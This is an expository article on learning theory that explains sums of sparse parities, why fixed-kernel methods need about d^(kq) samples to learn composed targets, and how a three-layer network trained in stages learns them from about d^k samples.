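# Sums of sparse parities as a test of hierarchical feature learning, and how many samples they require

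## What is a sum of sparse parities, and what does it test?

A sum of sparse parities is a polynomial formed by dividing many variables into separate groups of equal size, multiplying the variables within each group, and adding the products. Researchers in machine learning theory use these polynomials to build artificial learning problems. They place one inside a second function, generate examples from the combination, and ask how many examples a neural network needs to predict new ones well, and whether it recovers the polynomial along the way. The name goes back to Wang, Nichani and Lee's *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023), which proves that a three-layer network can learn such combinations from far fewer examples than a method whose internal representation stays fixed.

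### Parities and blocks

Given d inputs, each +1 or −1, a parity is the product of some subset of them. It equals +1 if the subset contains an even number of −1s and −1 if it contains an odd number. A *sparse* parity involves only a small number k of the d inputs. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares it to a light bulb with a row of switches, k of which matter. Flipping any one of those k toggles the bulb, whatever the position of the others. Knowing only some of the k inputs therefore doesn't help predict the parity. For example, if you know x₁ and x₂ but not x₃, the product x₁x₂x₃ is still equally likely to be +1 or −1.

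A sum of sparse parities contains many such products at once. Cut the inputs into disjoint sets of k variables, called blocks, write L for the number of blocks, and define

p(x) = (1/√L) · (λ₁ · product of block 1 + λ₂ · product of block 2 + … + λ_L · product of block L).

The λs are fixed weights. Their squares average 1, and they stay bounded as d grows. In the simplest case, they all equal 1.

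A case small enough for pencil and paper has d = 30 inputs and blocks of k = 3, hence L = 10 blocks, with all weights equal to 1. Number the inputs so that the blocks are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on up to {28, 29, 30}. (The learner does not know this numbering, and any reshuffling of the thirty labels gives an equally good problem.) Then

p(x) = (x₁x₂x₃ + x₄x₅x₆ + … + x₂₈x₂₉x₃₀)/√10.

Suppose inputs 2, 7, 8, 13, 14, 15, 20, 28 and 30 are −1 and the other twenty-one are +1. The blocks {1, 2, 3} and {19, 20, 21} each contain one −1 and the block {13, 14, 15} contains three, so the products of these three blocks are −1. Each of the other seven blocks contains either zero or two −1s, so its product is +1. The sum is 7 − 3 = 4, and p(x) = 4/√10, about 1.26. If only x₄ is flipped, the product of the second block changes sign, the sum drops to 2 and p(x) drops to about 0.63.

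Flipping any other input would also have changed the sum by exactly 2. All thirty variables matter equally, and none is informative by itself. With a single sparse parity of three variables, the other twenty-seven inputs would be irrelevant, and the task would be to find the three that matter. Here the task is to find how the thirty variables are grouped.

### Why distinct products are uncorrelated

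If the inputs are independent and each is +1 or −1 with probability one half, then p has mean 0, and the factor 1/√L makes its variance 1. This follows because the products of two different sets of variables are uncorrelated, a fact that most of the theory relies on.

O'Donnell (2021), in a textbook on the analysis of Boolean functions, proves in a few lines that the product of two different parities averages 0. Any variable the two parities share appears squared in their product, and the square of ±1 is 1, so the shared variables drop out. For example, x₁x₂x₃ times x₁x₄x₅ is x₂x₃x₄x₅. If the parities differ, at least one variable remains. The average of a product of independent variables is the product of their averages, and each of these averages is 0, so the whole product averages 0. If the parities are the same, no variable remains and the product is always 1.

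The variance of p is the average of p². The cross terms between different blocks average to zero, and the squared terms add up to (λ₁² + … + λ_L²)/L = 1. Because the blocks share no variables, their products are mutually independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. In the example, the sum of the ten products therefore has the same distribution as the number of heads minus the number of tails in ten tosses of a fair coin, and it equals 4 about 12% of the time.

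### Gaussian inputs and rotated blocks

Wang and colleagues prove their theorem for Gaussian inputs, where each xⱼ is an independent draw from the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The formula for p is the same, but the word "parity" no longer fits literally, since a product like 0.4 × (−1.7) × 0.9 has a size as well as a sign. In the correlation between two products, a shared variable now contributes the average of xⱼ², which is 1, and a variable that occurs in only one of them still contributes an average of 0. Distinct products therefore remain uncorrelated, and p still has variance 1. However, individual products can now take extreme values. The fourth power of x₁x₂x₃ averages 27 on Gaussian inputs, compared with 1 on ±1 inputs.

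Gaussian inputs also permit a more general definition, and it is the one that Wang and colleagues give. Choose kL directions vᵢⱼ in the d-dimensional input space, each of length 1 and all at right angles to one another (mathematicians call such a set orthonormal). Measure the input along each direction and multiply the measurements within each block:

p(x) = (1/√L) · Σᵢ λᵢ · ⟨vᵢ₁, x⟩⟨vᵢ₂, x⟩⋯⟨vᵢₖ, x⟩,

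where ⟨v, x⟩ is the dot product, the length of x along v. If the directions are the coordinate axes and L = d/k, so that the blocks use up all the inputs, this formula reduces to the earlier one. Wang and colleagues present that coordinate case as the source of the name "sum of sparse parities". It is the axis-aligned version of the problem. In the rotated version the directions are unknown and need not line up with any input.

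A rotated block can look quite different from an axis-aligned one. For example, let k = 2 and take the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 in the plane. The product of the two measurements is (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂)/2 = (x₁² − x₂²)/2, which has no x₁x₂ term. On Gaussian inputs, this block works as well as x₁x₂ because the Gaussian distribution is rotationally symmetric, so measurements along any perpendicular directions are also independent standard Gaussians. On ±1 inputs, the product is always 0 because both squares are 1. The rotated version therefore needs Gaussian inputs, while the axis-aligned version works on either kind.

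In the thirty-input example, a learner that knows the blocks are axis-aligned can work through a finite list of 4,060 possible triples of coordinates. If the blocks can be rotated, the possible directions form a continuum. Some learners cannot exploit axis alignment. A rotation-invariant learner, for example, makes the same predictions when the training and test inputs are rotated together. A fully connected network is rotation-invariant, apart from the effect of its random initialization, if its initial weights favour no direction. The network of Wang and colleagues meets this condition because its first-layer weights are random points on a sphere.

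The theorem also requires the number of blocks to grow in proportion to d. It covers both sums of sparse parities and a second family of polynomials, in which each term depends on only one direction.

### Sorting a function by degree

Parities form an orthonormal basis because they are mutually uncorrelated and each has an average square of 1. Any function of ±1 inputs can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of parities, called its Fourier expansion. The weight on each parity is the average of the function times that parity. O'Donnell gives the example of the majority vote of three bits, which equals (x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃)/2.

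The degree-k projection of a function keeps only the terms that are products of exactly k variables. For the majority vote, the degree-1 projection is (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/2, the degree-2 projection is 0, and the degree-3 projection is −x₁x₂x₃/2. In the thirty-input example, p has only degree-3 terms. Of the 4,060 possible triples, ten have weight 1/√10, about 0.32, and the rest have weight 0.

On Gaussian inputs, the powers of a variable do not form such a basis. The square z² has average 1, so it overlaps with the constant function, and z³ overlaps with z. Subtracting these overlaps and rescaling gives the Hermite polynomials 1, z, (z² − 1)/√2, (z³ − 3z)/√6 and so on. Since z³ = (z³ − 3z) + 3z, the function z³ has a degree-1 projection of 3z, even though it has no explicit linear term.

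O'Donnell notes that a polynomial in which no variable is raised to a power above 1 is already its own Hermite expansion. An axis-aligned p therefore has the same expansion on both kinds of input, and its degree-k projection is p itself. The rotated block (x₁² − x₂²)/2 also has only degree-2 terms in its Hermite expansion, because the constants subtracted from x₁² and x₂² cancel.

### The composed target

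The learner never observes p. The labels in the training data are values of

h(x) = g(p(x)),

where the link function g takes one number and returns one number. In the main theorem of Wang and colleagues g is a polynomial of degree q. The function h is the composed target, and p is the hidden feature inside it.

In the thirty-input example with g(z) = z³, the first input above has p(x) = 4/√10, about 1.26, so its label is h(x) = 64/(10√10), about 2.02. Flipping x₄ changes the label to 8/(10√10), about 0.25. The training set contains many such examples, each with only the thirty signs and the label. It does not include the blocks, the cube or the intermediate value p(x).

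Expanding p³ gives, among other terms, 120 products of three different blocks, such as x₁x₂⋯x₉, each containing nine variables. In general, h has degree kq. Someone who treats h as an unstructured polynomial has to fit a degree-9 polynomial in thirty variables, whereas someone who already has p only needs to fit a function of one variable.

The hierarchy being tested therefore has two steps, first p and then g. The polynomial p alone has only one level, because its terms all have the same degree and share no variables. Finding the block {1, 2, 3} helps in finding {4, 5, 6} only by ruling out three variables. In a staircase function such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, by contrast, each term extends the one before. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) uses a sum of two-variable parities as only the bottom level of a much deeper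 target.

### Counting samples, with fixed and with learned features

The sample complexity of a learner is the number of examples it needs to reach a given error, and in particular how that number grows with the number of inputs, d. Classical learning theory started from the question of how large a sample must be, as Zhao (2026) recounts in *From Approximation to Emergence*. Counting unknown coefficients gives a rough idea of the answer. A linear function of d inputs has d coefficients, and d noise-free examples are generally enough to solve for them. A weighted sum of all three-variable products has 4,060 coefficients at d = 30 and 34,220 at d = 60. Doubling d multiplies the number of coefficients by roughly 2³ = 8, so a learner that has to estimate each one separately needs about eight times as many examples, which is what it means for a sample count to grow like d³.

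A fixed-kernel learner fits a weighted sum of features that are chosen before any data is used. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) writes the prediction as Σⱼ Wⱼφⱼ(x), where training adjusts the weights Wⱼ but not the features φⱼ. The kernel is a function that measures the similarity of two inputs by comparing their features, which lets the learner use very long or infinite lists of features without writing them out. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives products of powers of the inputs as an example of such a list.

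Suppose the target is the single parity x₁x₂x₃. If the features are the thirty inputs themselves, the best weighted sum is the constant 0, because the target is uncorrelated with every input. If the features are instead all products of three inputs, the learner can represent the target exactly, but the other 4,059 features are useless. For the composed target with g(z) = z³, the features would have to include products of up to nine inputs.

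Feature learning is training that changes the features themselves to suit the target, though researchers use the term in different ways. According to *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), deep learning theorists speak of feature learning when a certain kernel, computed from the network's gradients, changes during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks, use "feature" for a part of the network that corresponds to a concept humans understand. The kernel definition is precise but reveals little about what the network has learned, while the interpretability definition is less precise but reveals more. A composed target allows a more direct check because p is known. One can compute the correlation between p and a quantity inside the trained network on fresh inputs, as Wang and colleagues do in their experiments.

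In their theorem, the three-layer network learns from about d^k samples, while a fixed kernel needs about d^(kq). Barzilai (2026), in *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features*, notes that earlier guarantees comparing learned with fixed features, including those for sparse parities and staircase functions, all assume a specific input distribution. The theorem of Wang and colleagues does too, since it requires Gaussian inputs. Barzilai proves an advantage in computing time that holds under every distribution, but for a different class of Boolean functions. Those functions also have blocks, but the network starts with a separate group of neurons for each block, so it doesn't have to learn the grouping.

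### Why theorists invent their targets

Nobody can write down the true features of a photograph or a sentence, so it is hard to tell whether a network trained on such data has found them. If we invent the target function, we know its features before training starts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list such solvable settings among the main reasons to expect a theory of deep learning, and compare them to the harmonic oscillator and the hydrogen atom in physics. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) describes the usual way to build a target, which is to compose functions that are each easy on their own into one that is hard as a function of the raw input. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) does this with two hidden layers of planted features, and its experiments track whether the network's features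 align with the planted ones and at what sample sizes they appear.

The most common simpler target with a known answer is the multi-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through a few directions. A network that finds those directions reduces a d-dimensional problem to one with a few dimensions. This reduction is impossible for a sum of sparse parities with L = d/k, because the value of p depends on all d directions. p is still a single number, but to benefit from this structure, a learner has to compute a nonlinear feature of the whole input.

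A partly correct guess at a parity's variables also gives a learner very little information. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) stress in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* that, for a single hidden parity, a guess at the set of variables has zero correlation with the labels unless it is exactly right. The same is true for each block of the sum. In the thirty-input example, x₁x₂x₃ has correlation 0.32 with p, while x₁x₂x₄, which has two of the three variables right, has correlation 0, just like x₁x₅x₉.

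Because the answer is known, researchers can distinguish between predicting p(x) with a small average error and block identification, which means naming the variables that belong together. A predictor that has nine of the ten blocks exactly right and omits the tenth has a mean squared error of 0.1, a tenth of the variance of p. With 3,000 inputs and 1,000 blocks, omitting one block adds only 0.001 to the error.

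## Why does a fixed kernel need so many samples?

Kernel regression fits a weighted sum ⟨a, φ(x)⟩, where φ(x) is the list of features fixed in advance and only the weights a depend on the labels. In ridge regression, the most common version, the weights minimize

Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨a, φ(xᵢ)⟩)² + λ‖a‖²,

where the sum runs over the n training examples and the constant λ ≥ 0 discourages large weights.

However long the list of features is, the solution has a simple form. Any part of a at right angles to all of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ) leaves the predictions on the training set unchanged and only makes ‖a‖ larger, so the best a has no such part. It is a combination of φ(x₁), …, φ(xₙ), and the predictor is

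f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + αₙK(x, xₙ),

where K(x, x′) = ⟨φ(x), φ(x′)⟩ is the kernel. The labels determine only the n numbers α₁, …, αₙ. The n functions K(x, xᵢ) depend on the kernel and the training inputs, so they are settled before anyone looks at a label.

### Counting directions

Every predictor that the method can return therefore lies in a space W of at most n dimensions. Hsu (2025), in *Dimension lower bounds for linear approaches to function approximation*, derives a sample bound from this fact alone. Take N possible targets that are mutually uncorrelated and have average square 1. The best approximation to a target within W is its projection onto W, and the squared error is 1 minus the squared length of that projection. For any single direction in W, the squared correlations with the N targets add up to at most 1. Since W has at most n perpendicular directions, the squared lengths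 of all N projections add up to at most n. The average error over the N targets is then at least 1 − n/N, and a kernel method that guarantees error ε for every target needs

n ≥ (1 − ε)N.

In the thirty-input example, a fixed kernel needs at least 3,654 examples to guarantee error 0.1 on all C(30,3) = 4,060 three-variable products. To guarantee error ε on all 2^d parities, it needs n ≥ (1 − ε)2^d examples, which is about 966 million at d = 30 and ε = 0.1.

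Hsu points out that the bound holds even if the learner chooses the inputs, as long as it chooses them all before seeing any labels. Computer scientists call such choices non-adaptive membership queries, and they make parities easy to learn for other algorithms. Suppose the target is an unknown parity over some subset of thirty variables. A learner can query the thirty inputs that contain exactly one −1. Each label is −1 if the variable set to −1 belongs to the parity and +1 if it doesn't, so the thirty labels identify the parity. A kernel method with the same thirty examples still has an average error of at least 1 − 30/2³⁰, because it can only fit a linear combination of thirty functions that were fixed before it saw the labels.

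### From single products to the composed target

On average, a sum of ten sparse parities is no easier to approximate than a single one. To see this, we divide the thirty variables into ten blocks at random and give each block weight +1 or −1 by tossing a coin. When we average the squared length of p's projection onto W, the random signs cancel the cross terms between blocks. This leaves the average squared length for the 4,060 individual products, which is at most n/4,060. With n = 406 examples, the average error is at least 0.9.

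The same calculation applies to the nine-variable terms of h = p³, which account for about 36% of its variance on ±1 inputs. With thirty inputs, there are C(30,9) = 14,307,150 products of nine variables, so a fixed kernel given a million examples captures on average at most 7% of this part of h. With sixty inputs, there are about 14.8 billion such products, roughly a thousand times as many. For general k and q, the number grows like d^(kq).

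So far the bound is an average over groupings, so a particular kernel could still have a lower error on a particular grouping. This can't happen with a rotation-invariant kernel, because its value K(x, x′) depends only on the lengths of x and x′ and the angle between them. Renumbering the coordinates of both x and x′ in the same way, or flipping the signs of the same coordinates in both, changes neither these quantities nor the distribution of the training inputs. The expected error of the best predictor in W is therefore the same for every grouping and every choice of signs, so it equals the average, and the bound applies to the specific grouping {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and so on.

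The kernel ⟨x, x′⟩³, for example, gives the same weight to all 4,060 products of three different coordinates. When we multiply it out, the term x₁x₂x₃ · x₁′x₂′x₃′ occurs six times, once for each order of the three indices, and so does the corresponding term for every other triple. The ten products that matter therefore get no more weight than the other 4,050.

### What a kernel learns at each sample size

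Counting gives a lower limit on the error, but more precise theorems describe which part of the target a kernel method learns. In *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) study any rotation-invariant kernel on inputs spread uniformly over a sphere. If n stays below d^(ℓ+1−δ) for some fixed δ > 0, then as d grows no kernel method learns anything about the part of the target above degree ℓ. Once n is well above d^ℓ log d, ridge regression learns the part up to degree ℓ, under mild conditions on the kernel. A target of degree k therefore takes about d^k samples, and h, which has degree kq, takes about d^(kq).

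These results hold for each target, not just the worst one. For example, x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on a single variable, yet a rotation-invariant kernel needs nearly d³ samples to do better than a constant guess.

They also cover some neural networks. A very wide network whose weights barely move during training behaves like a kernel method, whose kernel is called the neural tangent kernel. Ghorbani and colleagues note that for fully connected networks with Gaussian initial weights, this kernel is rotation-invariant at any depth. Adding layers therefore doesn't help unless training moves the weights substantially. In a simulation with d = 30 and d = 50, they fitted such a linearized network to the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ over all coordinates, and it did no better than a constant.

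Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021), in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods*, extend the theory to other input distributions, including uniform ±1 inputs. They make three main assumptions:

- Functions built from the kernel's leading features rarely take values far above their typical size.
- The weights that the kernel gives to its features do not fall off too quickly.
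- After removal of the leading features, K(x, x) is nearly the same for most inputs.

Their analysis also explains the mechanism. Ridge regression multiplies each coefficient of the target by approximately

nμ/(nμ + γ),

where μ is the weight that the kernel gives to that feature, and γ is λ plus the total weight of all the features that the sample is too small to learn. Even with λ = 0, the unlearned features act as a penalty on the rest. In the thirty-input example, the nine-variable products share their total weight equally, so each has one 14,307,150th of it. While they remain unlearned, γ is at least as large as that total, and the factor is at most n/(n + 14,307,150). For 100,000 examples it is below 1%. If the kernel gives the three-variable products a total weight equal to γ, the factor for those is 96%. The theorem is about large d, so these figures are only a rough guide at d =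 30.

As n grows, the error therefore falls in steps, one for each degree. Mei and colleagues illustrate this with a fourth-degree polynomial on a sphere in fifty dimensions. Degrees 1 and 2 each account for 40% of its average square, and degrees 3 and 4 for 10% each. In their simulations, the error was still clearly above zero at about 50³ = 125,000 samples. On ±1 inputs, h = p³ has only terms of degree 3 or 9, so its error falls in two steps. A kernel learns the degree-3 part from roughly d³ samples and then makes no further progress until it has roughly d⁹.

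How large d must be for such statements to apply is a separate matter. *Beyond NTK with Vanilla Gradient Descent* (2023) gives an explicit bound for kernels on the sphere, with a constant error whenever

n < d^k · (8k)^−(3k+1) · (ln d)^−(k+2).

For k = 3, the right-hand side is less than 1 until d reaches about four million, so for smaller d the bound doesn't rule out one sample being enough. The counting bound is much more informative at ordinary values of d.

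### From the sphere to Gaussian inputs

Wang and colleagues prove their network theorem for Gaussian inputs, but for the kernel's d^(kq) they cite a theorem by Ghorbani and colleagues for inputs on the sphere. That theorem doesn't automatically carry over to Gaussian inputs, because a kernel can use the length of the input, and a polynomial of high degree varies a lot with length. The two settings are still similar, since a Gaussian vector has a uniformly random direction and a length close to √d, typically within about 13% at d = 30.

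Donhauser, Wu and Yang (2021), in *How rotational invariance of common kernels prevents generalization in high dimensions*, prove a similar limit for a broad range of input distributions that includes Gaussian ones. If n grows like d^a, a rotation-invariant kernel learns polynomials of degree at most 2⌊2a⌋, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. On the uniform sphere, the limit is ⌊a⌋. For a target of degree 9, their bound only rules out sample sizes that grow more slowly than d^2.5, which is less than the d³ the network needs. They also assume a bounded target, but a polynomial of Gaussian inputs is unbounded. They acknowledge that the bound isn't tight, since they aimed to show that the obstacle exists well beyond the sphere.

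For sums of sparse parities, the counting argument shows how many samples a fixed kernel needs. It assumes that products of different sets of variables are uncorrelated, and that renumbering the variables or flipping their signs changes neither the input distribution nor the kernel. Gaussian inputs and a rotation-invariant kernel satisfy both conditions, so such a kernel needs a number of samples proportional to C(d, 9), which grows like d⁹. Rotated blocks are no easier to learn, because a rotation changes neither the kernel nor the Gaussian distribution.

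### Other input distributions

These lower bounds depend on the inputs having no preferred directions. If a few directions carry most of the variance, a kernel needs fewer samples. *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?* (2020) finds that the number of samples needed to learn a polynomial of degree ℓ is then about the ℓ-th power of an *effective* dimension, which can be much smaller than d. Donhauser and colleagues define one such measure as the total variance divided by the largest variance in any direction. In the thirty-input example this measure is 30, the same as the number of inputs, so the kernel doesn't need fewer samples.

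Biased inputs also change the problem. If each input is +1 with probability ¾ instead of ½, the correlation between x₁ and x₁x₂x₃ rises from zero to about 0.22. Learned features might therefore beat fixed ones only because theorists pick convenient distributions.

In 2026, Feldman and colleagues asked whether the advantage can survive if the learner has to succeed under every input distribution. The question concerns the *dimension complexity* of a class of ±1-valued functions, which is the smallest number of features, fixed in advance, such that every function in the class is the sign of some weighted sum of them. *VALG* (2026) gives a precise version: if a fully connected network with S parameters learns the class under every distribution in T steps of stochastic gradient descent, is the dimension complexity at most a constant times TS?

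Parities have dimension complexity exponential in d, but researchers generally believe that standard gradient training cannot learn all of them efficiently either, so Barzilai instead uses a class that Patel introduced earlier in 2026. The input consists of m blocks of m² Boolean variables each. Each block has a condition that requires some of its variables to take particular values, and the label is positive if at least one block meets its condition. With m = 2, for instance, the label could be positive when x₁ = 1 and x₃ = 0, or when x₆, x₇ and x₈ are all 1.

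The dimension complexity of this class is at least 2^(cm) for some constant c > 0. Patel had found a faster learner, but it was a specialized algorithm that works from statistical averages of the data. Barzilai shows that a two-layer network can also learn the class faster, by taking one noisy gradient step on the hidden layer and then fitting the output layer. For a fixed error, the running time is at most exp(C m^(2/3) log² m) for some constant C. This is far less than 2^(cm) for large m, so learned features can have an advantage even without a convenient distribution.

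The result has several limits, though. The running time grows faster than any polynomial in m. The gap opens only at very large sizes. With all constants set to 1, m^(2/3) ln² m drops below m only when m exceeds about 24 million, although the real crossover could come earlier because this compares an upper bound with a lower bound. The network isn't fully connected and the training isn't plain stochastic gradient descent, so the construction doesn't answer the version in *VALG* as it stands. The bound covers features and computing time but not samples. Most importantly for sums of sparse parities, Barzilai's network has the division into blocks built in.

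### A kernel that already knows the blocks

A kernel can have the blocks built in too, and then it needs very few samples. In the thirty-input example, its features can be all products of up to three different blocks. There are 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176 such products, and a weighted sum of them can represent h exactly, so a few hundred examples are enough. If we also know the weights of the blocks, we can compute p and use the kernel (1 + p(x)p(x′))³, which has four features, proportional to 1, p, p² and p³. Four noise-free examples with different values of p then determine the cubic g.

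This is consistent with the lower bounds, because the counting argument limits a kernel's average performance over all groupings. A kernel built for one grouping does well on that one but worse on nearly all the others. In their simulation with the sum of xᵢ³ − 3xᵢ, Ghorbani and colleagues built knowledge of the target into a network. They set the first-layer weights by hand so that each neuron depended on a single coordinate, and fitted only the output layer. The features were fixed, as in a kernel method, but the error was now well below that of a constant guess.

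Shi, Wei and Liang (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, prove a version of this contrast for inputs composed of patterns, where the label depends on how many of k relevant patterns are present. For each data distribution in their family, a small set of features allows a linear model to reach zero loss. The right set differs from one distribution to the next. For any N features chosen in advance, with values between −1 and 1, some distribution in the family forces a loss of at least

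p₀ · (1 − √(2N) · B/2^k),

where p₀ is the probability that an irrelevant pattern appears and B limits the size of the weights. To get well below p₀ on every distribution, N or B has to be exponentially large in k. A two-layer network that they train by gradient descent reaches any desired loss with a polynomial number of neurons, because training moves its features towards the relevant patterns.

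The lower bounds thus apply to features chosen without looking at the labels. Donhauser and colleagues regard a rotation-invariant kernel as the natural choice for someone who knows nothing about the target, and conclude that any prior knowledge has to be built into the kernel. For a sum of sparse parities, someone would have to find the blocks, or at least p, before choosing the kernel. The algorithm of Wang and colleagues gets this information from the training data by performing kernel regression twice, using the output of the first regression as the input to the second. Although each stage is a kernel method, the whole algorithm is not, because the features in the second stage depend on the labels used in the first.

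## How does a three-layer network learn the target from about d^k samples?

Wang and colleagues carry out both regressions inside a single neural network. The method works because the best degree-k polynomial approximation to h is almost a multiple of p. Fitting a degree-k polynomial to the labels therefore recovers p, up to scale and a small error, even though no training example contains a value of p.

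### A network with a bottleneck

The first part of the network computes

f(x) = u₁σ₁(⟨w₁, x⟩ + s₁) + u₂σ₁(⟨w₂, x⟩ + s₂) + …,

with one term for each of m₁ neurons. Neuron j measures the input along a direction wⱼ, adds a shift sⱼ, and applies the activation function σ₁, which is a polynomial of degree k. For k = 3 it could simply be the cube. The second part has m₂ neurons and computes the output

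ĥ(x) = f(x) + c₁ReLU(a₁f(x) + b₁) + c₂ReLU(a₂f(x) + b₂) + …,

where ReLU(t) is t for positive t and 0 otherwise.

In an ordinary three-layer network, each neuron in the second hidden layer receives its own weighted sum of the first layer's outputs. Here, every neuron in that layer receives the same number f(x), so the second part of the network gets all its information about the input through this bottleneck. The separate f(x) at the start of the formula is the residual link, which carries f(x) directly to the output. Wang and colleagues compare the bottleneck and the residual link to those in ResNet, a family of deep networks for image recognition.

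Only two of the six groups of weights ever change:

| Weights | Starting values | Training |
|---|---|---|
| wⱼ, directions of the first layer | random points on a sphere of radius 1/√2 | none |
| sⱼ, shifts of the first layer | Gaussian with variance 1/2 | none |
| uⱼ, weights that form f(x) | 0 | stage 1 |
| aᵢ, signs in the second layer | +1 or −1 at random | none |
| bᵢ, shifts of the second layer | random, with heavy tails | none |
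| cᵢ, output weights | 0 | stage 2 |

In the thirty-input example, the theorem requires somewhat more than 30³ = 27,000 neurons in the first layer. They have more than 30 × 27,000 = 810,000 incoming weights, all of which keep their random starting values.

### The training algorithm

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Draw two independent training sets of n examples each.
2. Give the weights their starting values. Since u and c start at 0, the network initially outputs 0 for every input.
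3. For T₁ steps, compute the gradient of the average squared error on the first training set with respect to u, add ξ₁u to it, and move u a small distance in the opposite direction.
4. Keep u as it is from now on. For T₂ steps, do the same with c, using the second training set and a constant ξ₂ in place of ξ₁.
5. Return the network.

The terms ξ₁u and ξ₂c are called weight decay. They pull the weights towards 0, which has the same effect as the penalty in ridge regression.

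Throughout stage 1 all the cᵢ are 0, so the network outputs f(x) alone. Without the residual link, the output would be 0 for every u, so the gradient with respect to u would also be 0 and stage 1 would not change u. The second training set makes the analysis easier because f, which depends on the first set in a complicated way after stage 1, is independent of the second. Stage 2 is therefore an ordinary regression with f(x) as its input.

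In each stage, the output is a linear function of the weights being trained. The squared error is therefore convex, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. This guarantee would no longer hold if all layers were trained at once, as they usually are in practice. Layer-wise training is a common simplification in this field. *The Computational Advantage of Depth* (2025) also proves its theorems for a staged procedure, but tests both layer-wise and joint training in simulations. Wang and colleagues also train all the weights together in their simulations.

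### The theorem and its conditions

Choose any constant α between 0 and 1. Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues applies if

- the first layer has m₁ ≥ d^(k+α) neurons,
- each training set has n ≥ d^(k+3α) examples, and
- the second layer has m₂ = d^α neurons.

With suitable learning rates and a number of steps polynomial in d, the average squared error on new inputs is then at most about d^(−α), up to powers of log d. For any fixed probability below 1, this bound holds with at least that probability once d is large enough.

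A larger constant α gives a smaller error but requires more samples. For k = 3, α = 0.1 requires d^3.3 examples and gives an error of order d^(−0.1), which only halves when d grows by a factor of 1,024. Setting α = 0.9 requires d^5.7 examples and gives an error of order d^(−0.9). Both sample counts are far below the d⁹ that a fixed kernel requires when g is a cubic. So "about d^k samples" means that the exponent can be as close to k as we like and the error still tends to 0, though perhaps very slowly.

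The theorem assumes that the inputs are Gaussian, the blocks lie along perpendicular directions, and each term of p has only degree-k parts in its Hermite expansion. The terms of p are then independent with mean 0. Fixed-degree polynomials of Gaussian inputs are also hypercontractive, meaning that the averages of their fourth, sixth and higher even powers are each at most a constant times the same power of their root mean square. The proof uses this property repeatedly to limit the effect of rare large values.

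The number of blocks L must grow in proportion to d, and the weights λᵢ must stay bounded, so that a few blocks cannot dominate p. Wang and colleagues note that any L that tends to infinity would also work, but with a larger error that more samples cannot remove.

The link function g must be a polynomial with bounded coefficients, and its average slope E[g′(z)] over a standard Gaussian z must be bounded away from 0. This average is the factor that multiplies p in the low-degree part of h. For g(z) = z³, the slope is 3z², which averages 3. The theorem doesn't apply to g(z) = z², because its slope is 2z, which averages 0. The theorem also assumes that h has mean 0, which one can arrange by subtracting the average label.

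The theorem also assumes that the activation σ₁ is a polynomial of degree exactly k, so whoever builds the network has to know the degree of the hidden feature. This assumption may not be necessary, because with about d^k samples a rotation-invariant kernel learns only the part of a target up to degree k, even if its features have higher degree. But the theorem doesn't cover that case.

### Stage 1 as a polynomial fit

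Each first-layer neuron computes a polynomial of degree k in the inputs, and so does any weighted sum of such neurons. Stage 1 can therefore only choose among polynomials of degree at most k. Write h_low for the part of h up to degree k. Terms of different degree are uncorrelated, so for every choice of u

average of (f − h)² = average of (f − h_low)² + average of (h − h_low)².

The higher-degree part of h contributes only the last term, which doesn't depend on u. Minimizing the error on h is therefore the same as minimizing the error on h_low.

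The width exponent in the theorem comes from representing h_low with random neurons. Wang and colleagues show that an infinitely wide first layer can produce the degree-k part of h exactly, with coefficients whose average square is of order d^k. A layer with only m₁ random neurons leaves a squared error of order d^k/m₁, because it replaces the average over all neurons with an average over a sample. With m₁ = d^(k+α), this error is of order d^(−α).

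The number of examples has to keep the network from fitting accidents of the training set. The weight decay in stage 1 keeps the length ‖u‖ below a constant times √(d^(k+α)/m₁). For all networks whose weights obey this limit, the error on the training set differs from the error on new inputs by at most about

‖u‖ · √(m₁/n), which is of order √(d^(k+α)/n).

Setting n = d^(k+3α) makes this d^(−α) as well. The width m₁ no longer appears, so making the first layer wider than necessary increases computing time but requires no extra samples.

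In the thirty-input example with ±1 inputs, stage 1 estimates the coefficients of a polynomial of degree at most 3, which has 1 + 30 + 435 + 4,060 = 4,526 of them. A polynomial of degree at most 9 has 22,964,087 coefficients.

### What the fit contains

It remains to find out what h_low is. For g(z) = z³ and ±1 inputs, a short calculation gives the exact answer. Let Y₁, …, Y_L be the products of the L blocks, all with weight 1, and let S be their sum, so that p = S/√L. Multiplying out S³ produces three kinds of term:

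- The cube Yᵢ³ of a single block equals Yᵢ, since Yᵢ is +1 or −1.
- A product such as Yᵢ²Yⱼ with two different blocks equals Yⱼ. For each Yⱼ there are 3(L − 1) such terms.
- A product YᵢYⱼYₗ of three different blocks contains 3k different variables. Each such product occurs six times, once for every order.

Hence S³ = (3L − 2)S + 6·(sum of all products of three different blocks), and dividing by L^(3/2) gives

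p³ = (3 − 2/L)·p + a remainder of degree 3k.

With L = 10 and k = 3, this is p³ = 2.8p plus a remainder of degree 9. The multiple of p has variance 2.8² = 7.84. The remainder is a sum of 120 uncorrelated products, each with coefficient 6/10^(3/2), so its variance is 120 × 36/1,000 = 4.32. The multiple of p accounts for 64% of the total variance of 12.16, and the remainder for 36%. As L grows, the two variances tend to 9 and 6, and the shares to 60% and 40%.

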